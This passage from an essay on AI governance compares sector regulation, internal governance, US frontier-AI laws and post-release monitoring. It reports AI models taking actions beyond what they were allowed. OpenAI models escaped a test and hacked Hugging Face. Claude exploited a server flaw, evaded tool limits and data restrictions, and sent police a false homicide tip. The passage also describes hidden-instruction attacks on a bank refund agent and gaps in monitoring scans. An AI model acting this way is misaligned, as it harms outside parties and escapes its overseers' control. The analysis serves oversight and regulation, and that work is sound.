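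California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after a crash in October 2023, citing safety and misrepresentation. Under federal rules, US carmakers certify their own vehicles against safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall afterwards. Britain chose approval in advance, and under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ministers can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without human control. They can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. The Act's benchmark for safety is a careful and competent human driver, which could not be used to assess a loan model.

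### Risk by sector or by use

Koshiyama and colleagues object to classing risk by sector alone. Healthcare is a high-risk sector, but a chatbot that books a clinic's appointments is about as dangerous as one that books haircuts. If the clinic had to validate the chatbot like a diagnostic device, it would probably go back to taking bookings by phone, and regulators would have less time for software that reads scans.

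The objection is sound, but it applies to few regulators. In its 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission proposed to call a system high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky, and said a hospital's appointment system normally wouldn't qualify. US law excludes software for administrative tasks such as scheduling appointments from the definition of a medical device. The OCC distinguishes between two uses inside one bank, the payments agent and the drafting tool. The FDA's discussion paper would rate generative devices by clinical significance and autonomy. Even *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, supports rating them by consequence and independence.

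Koshiyama and colleagues themselves sort AI systems by use when they match typical applications to levels of audit access. Within finance, they place credit scoring at level four of seven, where the auditor sees the system's inputs and real outcomes, and algorithmic trading at level six, where the auditor also knows what the model was trained to optimise.

Classifying AI systems by use is also difficult, because somebody has to say what the use is, and the seller usually does so first. If a patient types "crushing pain in my chest, any appointments?" and a clinic's booking chatbot offers Thursday at two, the chatbot is doing triage, even though the clinic bought it to schedule appointments. A regulator that relied on the vendor's description would never examine it.

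Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned in November 2026 that a company can't escape financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider if its AI agent gives advice or makes payments (Seers, 2026, *UK Financial Watchdog Delivers AI Warning as Meta Launches Adapted Muse*). The same day, Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain, where it can renew car insurance but, unlike the American version, can't read bank balances to give personal financial guidance. The FCA's rules on particular activities may well have shaped the product before any auditor saw it.

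The risk rating of an AI system should depend on how it is used, and the sector's regulator is often the best judge of that. A health regulator, for example, knows what patients say to receptionists. But some uses have no sector regulator. Employers in every industry hire people, which is partly why New York City wrote a law for hiring software rather than for a sector.

### One model in every sector

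A harder objection is that the vendor's agents for the bank, the hospital, the airline and the letting agents may all run on one general-purpose model from a developer that none of their regulators supervises. Suppose the developer updates the model and the new version more readily obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email. Every agent acquires the fault at the same time. The bank's examiners may see some odd refunds and the health regulator some odd advice, but neither has much reason to connect them.

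The FDA's change plans don't solve this, because a device maker can describe its own planned changes in advance but not what another company will do to the underlying model. Bank validators have a similar problem when a vendor won't show them its code or data. If each regulator did examine the model, the developer would face the same questions many times, and the regulators would compete for the same few specialists.

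Defenders of the sector approach can answer that harm occurs in use, so the company that sells or runs the product must prove that it works, whatever model it contains. A hospital supplier can insist on a fixed version of the model and test the next version before switching. This is a good answer for faults that show up in the supplier's tests, but a poor one for rare faults or those that appear only under attacks the supplier hasn't thought of.

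They can also point to a proposal in the FDA's discussion paper. Some of the paper's 26 questions are about device master files for foundation models, also called general-purpose models (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). A supplier uses a master file to give the FDA confidential information, which device makers can refer to without seeing. The FDA could then study one file and use what it learned in reviewing every device built on that model. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA also raised the possibility of monitoring the foundation model after release.

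This is the best of the replies because it gives a sector regulator information about the model without making the regulator responsible for every use. But the developer has to agree to file that information, and the FDA would still see only the medical uses. The bank's examiners would need their own file or permission to read the FDA's.

The remaining option is to add a general authority to oversee models and leave products to the sector regulators. The EU has done this in the AI Act, which puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Someone who favours sector regulation can accept this arrangement, but would have to concede that sector regulators can't do the whole job.

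### A medical device under two EU laws

EU law already combines general and sector rules for products such as the brain-scan software. The Medical Device Regulation requires the maker to show clinical benefit and acceptable risk, and for most diagnostic software a notified body must check the evidence. Because the software needs that outside check, the AI Act classes it as high-risk and adds its own general requirements.

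The maker follows a single procedure, the one in the device law, and the notified body checks the device against the AI Act's requirements at the same time, provided the body has the necessary AI expertise. The maker can keep one technical file and sign one declaration. A booking chatbot with no medical purpose doesn't go through this procedure.

Assessors also ask different questions about the same fact under the two laws. Suppose the training scans came almost entirely from patients over 60. An assessor applying the AI Act asks whether the data represent the people on whom hospitals will use the software, while one applying the device law asks whether the software misses bleeds in younger patients and what happens to them if it does. The sector rule therefore helps determine how serious a gap in the data is, once the general rule has prompted the maker to look for one.

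The AI Act even has a general counterpart to the FDA's change plan. A system that continues to learn after release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance and the first assessment covered.

The 2026 amendment kept this combined procedure for medical devices, but because of the postponement, a notified body has to apply only the device law to the brain-scan software until August 2028. In December 2025, in a separate revision of the device rules, the Commission had proposed treating medical devices much as machinery has since been treated. Under that proposal, device makers would have one law to read, but the general requirements could come to differ between sectors as each adapted them.

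### Dividing the work

Much of the dispute is about facts that nobody has collected, the most useful of which would be the causes of failures. If investigators in health, banking and transport recorded whether each serious incident began in the underlying model, in the product built on it or in the way people used it, lawmakers could see where a general authority would prevent most harm. If a large share began in shared models, the case for testing those models once, centrally, would be stronger. If most were like the case of the chatbot that gave a patient having a heart attack an appointment for Thursday, the sector regulators should get the money and the staff.

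From August 2028 the EU will also provide a rough comparison. Machine makers will meet the AI requirements through their own sector's law, while medical device makers will use the combined procedure unless the law changes again. Researchers could compare how long assessments take, what they cost and how many serious faults assessors catch before release. Machines and medical devices differ in too many ways for a clean experiment, so it may be more useful to measure how often assessors find a fault under the AI Act's requirements that the sector's own rules would have missed. If that hardly ever happens, the Act's general requirements are mostly paperwork for sectors that already have a strong regulator.

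A general rule would still matter for the letting agents, who have no sector regulator. Without it, they would have to rely on whatever the vendor decides to tell them.

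## The case for governance inside the organisation

The vendor can tell the letting agents only what its own staff know and have written down. Supporters of internal governance argue that only the people who build and run an AI system see its design while it is still easy to change. Suppose an engineer at the vendor lets the customer-service agent read a customer's whole email thread instead of just the latest message. The agent gives better answers, but a fraudster now has more places to hide an instruction to approve a refund. A colleague who spots this in a design meeting can get it changed that afternoon. An auditor may also find it a year later, but by then four customers depend on the agent, so it is harder to change.

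Supporters also point out that an outside assessor can check only what the organisation has recorded and made somebody's job. If a customer complains about something the agent did in March, and nobody recorded which version was running, an auditor probably can't find out what went wrong. If nobody was responsible for approving updates, the auditor can report the gap but has no approvals to examine.

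### Decisions, people and records

Koshiyama and colleagues divide governance into non-technical and technical parts. The non-technical part starts with decision rights. The bank might let a product manager change the agent's wording, but require the head of customer service to approve anything that moves money. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) advises companies not to split ultimate responsibility for AI risk among several executives, because each may then take less responsibility.

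The bank also has to train the people who oversee the agent and give them enough time. An employee who must review 400 refunds an hour has nine seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them.

Before release, the bank carries out an impact assessment. Staff describe what the agent is for, list the people it could affect, estimate how badly and how often it could harm them, and decide what to change. A named manager then accepts whatever risk remains. The assessment can reveal harms that no accuracy test would catch. For example, the agent blocks lost cards on request, so an abusive partner could use it to cut off a victim's money even with the agent working as intended. The bank could respond by sending a code to the cardholder's own phone before blocking the card. EU data-protection law already requires a similar assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people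 at high risk. Koshiyama and colleagues report that there have been calls for AI assessments to cover human rights and social and environmental effects as well.

Some companies may also appoint a responsible AI officer, modelled on the data protection officer, so that staff and regulators know whom to ask. But an officer without the authority to delay a release mostly serves to take the blame when something goes wrong.

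Technical governance makes the system's activity traceable. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest that designers state in advance what an algorithm is supposed to do, so that others can later judge whether it did. The bank would then need logs showing what each customer wrote, what data the agent looked up, what actions it took and who approved them. Version control records every change to the model, its instructions and its settings, and who made it.

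The bank also needs measurements of the four properties that Koshiyama and colleagues list:

- For robustness, testers misspell questions, rephrase them and hide instructions in them, and check that a person can take over if the agent fails.
- For bias, they compare error rates between groups. If the agent wrongly blocks 2% of younger customers' cards and 5% of older customers', somebody has to find out why. One possible cause is that the developers had too few examples from older customers.
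- For explainability, they check whether the reason the agent gives for refusing a refund matches the rule that it should have applied.
- For privacy, they try to extract other customers' details, and remove the agent's access to data it doesn't need.

Generative AI makes this record-keeping harder. Many companies built their controls for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, so an investigator can rerun an old case. A language model may answer differently the second time, so the log has to contain the original answer. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports exploratory research in the actuarial profession, which found that governance frameworks built for deterministic models were under strain from generative AI.

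### Three lines of defence

Records are of little use if nobody has the job of questioning them. The three lines of defence model, whose best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, assigns that job. The first line is the teams that build and run a system, who are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who help and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board of directors. Outside directors need this independent source of information because most of them work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

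Suppose the bank wants to install a new version of the agent and raise its refund limit from £50 to £200.

The product manager's team, in the first line, replays 2,000 past conversations. The old version made six wrong refunds and the new one makes four, but the most these errors could cost rises from £300 (six refunds of £50) to £800 (four of £200). The team adds these figures to the impact assessment and asks to go ahead.

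The second-line risk team notices that all 2,000 conversations came from honest customers. It writes 500 more in which a fraudster tries to talk the agent into a refund, and the new version pays out in 15 of them, or 3%. That rate is low, but a fraudster can keep trying, so the risk team objects to the higher limit. The head of customer service agrees to release the new version with the old limit and to have staff approve anything larger, and the bank files the objection with the decision. If the head of customer service had overruled the risk team, the chief risk officer could have taken the dispute to the board's risk committee.

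The internal auditors, who form the third line, don't approve the release. Some months later, they examine the year's ten releases and find that three went live before the risk team replied. They report this to the board's audit committee, which tells management to change the release software so that it rejects any version without a recorded approval. The committee could also hire an external auditor to check whether the three lines work, an option that *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) mentions.

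The model is popular. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of internal audit professionals who knew the model said their organisation followed it, and a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in which 88% said the same. But he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence, which covers only internal audit, is a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany. It found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. The survey was small and measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that internal audit reduced harm.

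Schuett cites critics who say that risk staff may be too close to the people who make the money, may lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. In the invented example, the risk team found the fraud problem only because it wrote its own tests. Critics also say that internal audit often comes too late, as it did for the bank's three unapproved releases. Schuett replies that these faults depend on how a company sets up the three lines model and whom it employs. That is plausible, but it means that an outsider learns little from hearing that a company has three lines.

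### Safety frameworks that state law requires

In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that big technology companies or AI labs had adopted the model. Since then, three American states have passed laws that require the largest developers to put their internal governance in writing. The laws apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

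AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025, a database copy of the Californian law), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same wording to require each developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They define this as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

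The framework has to explain how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It also has to cover the use of outside assessors and recognised standards, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft, the response to incidents, and the internal governance for putting all this into practice. The developer must explain when it will update the framework and how it manages risks from its own use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

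The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. It also sends the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries of internal use support the argument for internal governance, because a model can be dangerous before any customer has it.

The main differences are in timing and enforcement:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
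|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its framework duty (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Once the law is in effect, large developers must file a statement naming their owners and a contact for officials. New York's financial services department has broad powers to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance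 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois stop developers from punishing a covered employee who tells the authorities or a manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. But the rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger may well not be covered. In California, the state's general whistleblower law would still protect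 that engineer for reporting a violation, but the new protection for reporting a danger would not apply.

A developer that violates its own framework now breaks the law and faces a penalty, whereas compliance used to be voluntary. But the developer still chooses its own thresholds, and can weaken them later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so it is unlikely to determine whether the company delays a valuable model.

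In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definitions help to explain why. A critical safety incident normally requires death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI system can therefore break into another company's computers without triggering any duty to report. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

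The hack is evidence against relying on internal governance alone, since OpenAI's own controls failed to contain its models. It also shows why internal governance matters, because the failure happened during testing, which a certifier of finished products would not normally see.

### Marking their own work

Sceptics object that companies with internal governance assess their own work. The bank writes the tests, sets the pass mark and pays the internal auditors. Internal governance falls short on the second test of accountability (to whom?), because the product manager answers to executives and the executives answer to the board, but none of them has to answer to the customer whose card the agent blocked.

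Supporters reply that internal records make outside checks possible. An auditor who has the bank's release file can rerun the 500 fraud conversations, read the risk team's objection and compare the date of each approval with the date of each release. An auditor without the file could still test the agent, but would not discover that three versions had skipped review. Schuett adds that outside auditors may lack context, may not get sensitive information and usually see a company at only one point in time, so he wants external audit as well as internal audit.

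The reply is persuasive only if outsiders can demand the records and the company can't choose what to leave out. But employees who expect a regulator to read their objections may stop writing them down. The state laws address a small part of this problem. For example, a developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, and some AI companies have let outside assessors work inside the company.

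### Who is responsible along the supply chain

Internal governance also has to work across companies, in this case the model's developer, the vendor and the bank. Koshiyama and colleagues leave the division of responsibility largely open, but suggest a comparison with product safety law, which places most obligations on the manufacturer and lesser but still serious ones on distributors and retailers.

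The comparison works less well for AI because the bank can change what the product does after buying it. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an email and the agent pays a £200 refund. The developer trained a model that follows such instructions too readily, the vendor gave it access to emails and refunds, and the bank raised the refund limit. It seems reasonable to hold each company responsible for what it could have tested or changed. The developer should then test the model against hidden instructions and tell vendors about known weaknesses. The vendor should test the whole agent and limit its access. The bank should set the refund limit, train its staff and watch for fraud.

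Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. The American state laws do less to settle who is responsible. The New York State Senate's text preserves a large developer's right to argue that some other person or factor is responsible for a harm. All three states also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The developer and the software vendor could therefore each blame the other's product.

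Contracts have to fill much of the gap. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* expects vendors to repeat the SB 53 disclosures in their own documents, and advises employers to ask vendors whether they comply. The advice is sensible but of limited use to the bank, because a framework for catastrophic risk need not mention fee refunds. The bank would gain more from a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before the underlying model changes, provide access to the logs after an incident, and warn the bank promptly when another customer finds a fault. The vendor needs similar terms from the developer, because it can't warn the bank about a model update it doesn't know about.

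## The case for monitoring systems after release

Even if a contract required notice of every model update, the bank would learn only about changes that a supplier chose to make. Supporters of monitoring point out that customers and attackers also change what they do, without notice. Suppose testers find in March that the customer-service agent misstates a fee in one conversation in a hundred. In May the vendor connects the agent to a new fee database in which some entries are out of date. In July customers start asking about foreign-card charges, which hardly came up in the tests. In September somebody posts on a forum a message that reliably gets the agent to refund fees nobody paid. The March figure was correct, but by autumn the bank can learn very little from it about how the agent is performing.

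An audit conclusion that is accurate when it is reached can become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have some interest in frequent audits. But the bank's example depends only on ordinary events.

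### What 5,000 clean tests leave open

The case for monitoring is stronger because no realistic number of tests before release can establish that an agent almost never fails. Suppose testers put 5,000 questions to an agent and it makes no serious mistake. If the agent makes serious mistakes on a share *p* of questions, the chance that *n* independent tests find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the failure rate at which testers would still see a clean run 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small failure rates the answer is close to 3/*n*, or about 0.06% for 5,000 questions.

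Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. With 5,000 clean tests it is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, and an agent with that failure rate would fail 600 times in a million conversations. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need three million clean tests. (The 300 million miles that a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death come from the same formula.)

The bound also holds only if the tests are independent, if they resemble the conversations the agent will have, and if whoever marks them notices every failure. Tests of ordinary questions may come close to meeting these conditions, but adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, do not.

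When the bank's risk team wrote 500 conversations with a fraudster, the agent paid out in 15. Suppose the vendor fixes the fault and the agent then passes all 500. The formula would give a bound of 0.6%, but that bound is unreliable because the vendor repaired the agent against those same conversations. The 500 may also be variations on 20 tricks, which would make them closer to 20 tests, and the bound for 20 is about 14%. Even that figure assumes that real fraudsters pick their tricks at random from the same pool, when in practice they keep trying until one works and then reuse it many times. If the agent passes, the bank learns only that these testers found no way in with the time they had.

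### Risks that nobody has listed

Koshiyama and colleagues sort the risks in a matrix, by whether they are technical and whether anyone knows about them in advance:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Bias, safety, explainability, data protection | Breakdowns, the form an attack will take |
| Non-technical | Governance, oversight, staff training, authorisation | Loss of trust or reputation, psychological and social effects, loss of skills |

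Koshiyama and colleagues assign known risks to technical audits and impact assessments. For unknown risks they propose red teaming, a systematic search for weaknesses by people acting as hostile outsiders. At the bank, a red team might be given a goal, such as getting £50 it isn't owed, and be free to choose its methods. One member might hide instructions in an email, while another phones the product team, poses as a new manager and asks someone to raise the refund limit. The team records what worked, the bank and the vendor fix those weaknesses, and the team tries again. The bank can also permanently check live conversations for each trick that worked. Koshiyama and colleagues hope red teams will publish their methods so that other companies can learn from them, though fraudsters could use them too.

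People have already thought of the risks labelled "unknown" in the table, but the bank doesn't know what form they will take. Red teams are good at finding the form of an attack because they can imitate an attacker. They are much less useful for slow, non-technical risks. For example, an afternoon's red-team exercise won't reveal that the bank's staff are gradually forgetting how to work out fees by hand, but the bank would notice if it recorded how long customers wait each time the agent is switched off.

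### How many cases it takes to notice a change

Monitoring also has statistical limits, because detecting a small rise in the error rate takes many decisions. Suppose the agent has always got 2% of its refund decisions wrong, and the bank wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise (the test's "power"). With a standard one-sided test, it needs about 1,400 decisions. It would expect 28 errors among them at the old rate and 42 at the new rate. An alarm set at 37 errors would roughly meet both requirements. If the bank has to estimate the old rate from an earlier sample, it needs about 3,000 decisions from each period.

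Rare faults are far harder to track. Detecting a rise from one failure in 10,000 to two takes about 90,000 cases.

All these calculations count only cases where somebody knows whether the agent was right. If the agent makes 2,000 refund decisions a day, it makes 1,400 in less than a day. But if the bank's staff can check only 50 a day, they need four weeks to check that many, and in that time the extra percentage point of errors adds about 560 wrong decisions.

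The bank could keep a control chart instead of running one test, a method factories have used since the 1920s. Each week staff plot the number of errors in a sample against a centre line for the normal rate and a limit three standard deviations above it. With 350 decisions a week, the centre line is at 7 errors, and staff investigate any week with 15 or more. Chance alone produces such a week less than once in a hundred. The chart catches a sudden breakdown at once. A rise in the error rate to 3%, however, would push the count over the limit in only about one week in ten, so the bank might not detect it for two months or more. A cumulative chart, which adds up each week's excess over the normal rate, detects small lasting rises sooner.

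The bank can also monitor the questions, which doesn't require knowing whether the answers were right. Data drift is a change in the system's inputs, such as questions about foreign-card charges rising from 5% to 20% of the total. Software can detect this within hours, but it is only a hint of a problem, because the agent may handle the new questions well. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer to the same question, such as when the bank alters its fees and the agent keeps quoting the old ones. The questions look the same as before, so finding the fault requires comparing answers with outcomes. Koshiyama and colleagues therefore reserve this analysis for auditors who can see real outcomes.

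Some outcomes are known too late to be much help. A bank may need two years to find out whether a loan-scoring model has started approving people who can't repay, and it may keep lending to them in the meantime. The bank can use early signs, such as missed payments in the first three months, if those predicted defaults in the past. It never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Complaints arrive sooner, but only from customers who noticed the mistake and had time to write.

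### What a green light hides

Managers won't read forty control charts, so somebody has to summarise them. Koshiyama and colleagues recommend a traffic-light display, with green for high performance, amber for satisfactory and red for poor. For audits, they use green for a compliant system with high performance, amber for a compliant system with low performance, and red for a non-compliant system. A manager who sees amber therefore needs to know which scale is in use.

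The display is useful because it makes it obvious when someone has to act, but it doesn't show where the thresholds are or who chose them. It can also hide differences between groups of customers, because it shows an average. Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 conversations and the bank shows green for anything under 2%. If 500 of the conversations were in Polish and half the mistakes occurred in them, Polish-speaking customers got a wrong answer one time in ten while the display showed green. Small samples can also mislead, because no errors in 30 conversations is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. And a badly built display may stay green when the logs stop arriving, since it has no errors to count.

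These faults are easy to fix in principle. The bank can show the number of cases beside each light, split the figures by group and add a grey light for missing data. But these changes don't help with a risk that no light covers.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described such a risk in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports actions that Claude took on real websites during the company's testing and internal use. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms it should not have, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

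In one test, a program told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains the flaw in the instructions, which prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

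Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, though its own report gives the 8th. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Most of it was the 72 days Anthropic took to notice the tip, and reporting it took another nine or ten. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police hadn't noticed it either and no detective spent time on it. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, but the police's spam filter, rather than any control at Anthropic, limited the damage.

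An earlier search shows how hard this kind of monitoring is. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In those transcripts they found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

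Few companies could monitor on this scale, but the process still has weak points. The first stage discarded 98% of the transcripts, so anything it wrongly dismissed never reached the second. The reviewer was also a Claude model and may share blind spots with the models it was reviewing. Anthropic published the result on 9 September and found the police tip nineteen days later. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because the search was for break-ins and the tip was an untrue sentence in a public form, but it illustrates how a search tends to find the kind of fault it was designed for. The missing transcripts were found because somebody outside the company was going to look at them.

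Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built software that blocked all the reported cases when staff tested it on them. That test is a sensible minimum, but like rerunning the risk team's 500 fraud conversations after the repair, it doesn't show whether the software would block new cases.

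All of this happened inside the company, on tasks no customer had set, so monitoring only customers' use of a released product would have missed it.

### Monitoring duties in EU law

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a plan for post-market monitoring. The provider must then systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Much of this data has to come from customers. For the loan-scoring tool, the provider would need banks to report which borrowers defaulted, and perhaps how rejection rates differ between age groups.

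Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

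Incident reporting involves a body outside the company that can ask questions and impose consequences, which a company's own dashboard lacks. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection as one of the aims. But the final deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. Had the fifteen-day limit applied to the false police tip, Anthropic would have met it with several days to spare, even though the tip was by then eleven weeks old. A provider that monitors badly learns of fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. The monitoring duty is meant to prevent this, but its success depends heavily on whether authorities check the monitoring plans and ask to see the data rather than wait for reports.

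The duties also leave out a lot. The bank's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so neither duty applies to it. Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the reporting duty is unlikely to have much effect before December 2027.

### Audit findings that lapse

A certificate normally expires on a set date, which has little to do with how much the system changes. The bank's agent may change completely in a month or hardly at all in three years. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer holds.

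An audit of the agent might find that it misstates fees in fewer than one conversation in a hundred, provided that the underlying model is the version the auditor tested, the agent sees only a customer's latest message, and at least nine in ten conversations are in English. Software could check all three conditions every day. If the vendor gave the agent access to whole email threads, as its engineer wanted to, the finding would lapse the same day, and anyone who looked it up would see that it had lapsed.

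Different parts of an organisation also change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at intervals, reviewing the system again after a major release or serious incident, and using continuous automatic checks for its settings and everyday behaviour.

The conditions that cancel an audit finding are hard to write. Loose conditions can leave a finding in force after the facts have changed, but if the conditions are too strict, every minor update cancels the finding, and the bank either has no valid assurance for half the year or learns to ignore the lapses. A reasonable compromise is to have small changes trigger a small retest that the auditor has specified in advance, much as the FDA's change control plans do for medical devices. Software cannot check every assumption, however. For example, an auditor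 may well have assumed that nobody knows a reliable way to trick the agent, and no setting will change when somebody finds one.

The signal that a finding has lapsed should go directly to the auditor or to a public register, because the vendor controls the version number and loses sales if the finding lapses.

### Privacy, cost and false alarms

To monitor an agent, the bank has to keep the messages customers send it, including private details. Checking for bias may also require customers' age or ethnicity. The bank can reduce the intrusion by removing names, reading only a random sample and limiting who may open the logs. Deleting logs quickly also protects customers, but it destroys evidence of faults that take time to appear. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have had no record of the July tip by the time it looked for one. For high-risk systems, the AI Act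 requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That seems a fair balance for a refund agent but is too short for a loan model whose errors take two years to appear.

Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. At five minutes each, checking 1,400 decisions takes one person about three weeks. The vendor could divide the work among its four customers and pool their results, which would also reveal a shared fault sooner, but the hospital may not be allowed to share its records. Insurers that cover AI losses would also have reason to pay for some of the checking. A model can do the first reading more cheaply than a person, but then somebody has to check a sample of what the model passed.

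Staff tend to stop responding to alarms that are usually false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If the bank tests 200 measures every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it gets about ten false alarms a week. If a real fault appears once a month, more than 97% of the alarms are false, and staff will soon close them unread. Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but also delays the detection of real faults. It makes more sense to set each threshold according to how serious a fault would be, with a sensitive alarm for anything that moves money and a less sensitive one for tone of voice. Software can also respond to some problems automatically, for example by stopping the agent from paying any more refunds if the number in an hour exceeds three times the usual level, until somebody has looked.

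Another objection is that even perfectly run monitoring can detect a failure only after somebody has suffered it. This is tolerable at the bank, which can reverse a wrong refund and apologise, but not for brain-scan software that starts missing bleeds, and still less for a model that could help someone build a weapon. When harm can't be undone, monitoring has to supplement strict testing and limits on what the system may do, and a company shouldn't use it as a reason to release early.

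### How long a finding stays valid

Yearly audits, three-year certificates and findings that expire when a specified condition is met all rely on guesses about how quickly assurance goes out of date. Auditors could measure this instead by taking, for example, 100 findings about different systems and repeating the tests after one month, three months, six months and a year. Each round would need new questions, in case a developer had trained its model on the old ones, and enough of them to distinguish a real change from chance. The results would show what share of findings still held at each date. If 95 still held after three months but only 50 after a year, yearly audits would be too infrequent.

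The auditors should also record what had changed each time a finding failed. If nearly all the failures followed a model update or another change the company knew about, retesting after such changes would be enough, and constant monitoring might not justify the expense and loss of privacy. If many findings failed when nobody had knowingly changed anything, tying findings to version numbers would create false confidence, so every finding would also need a short expiry date.

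## The case for independent auditors with inside access

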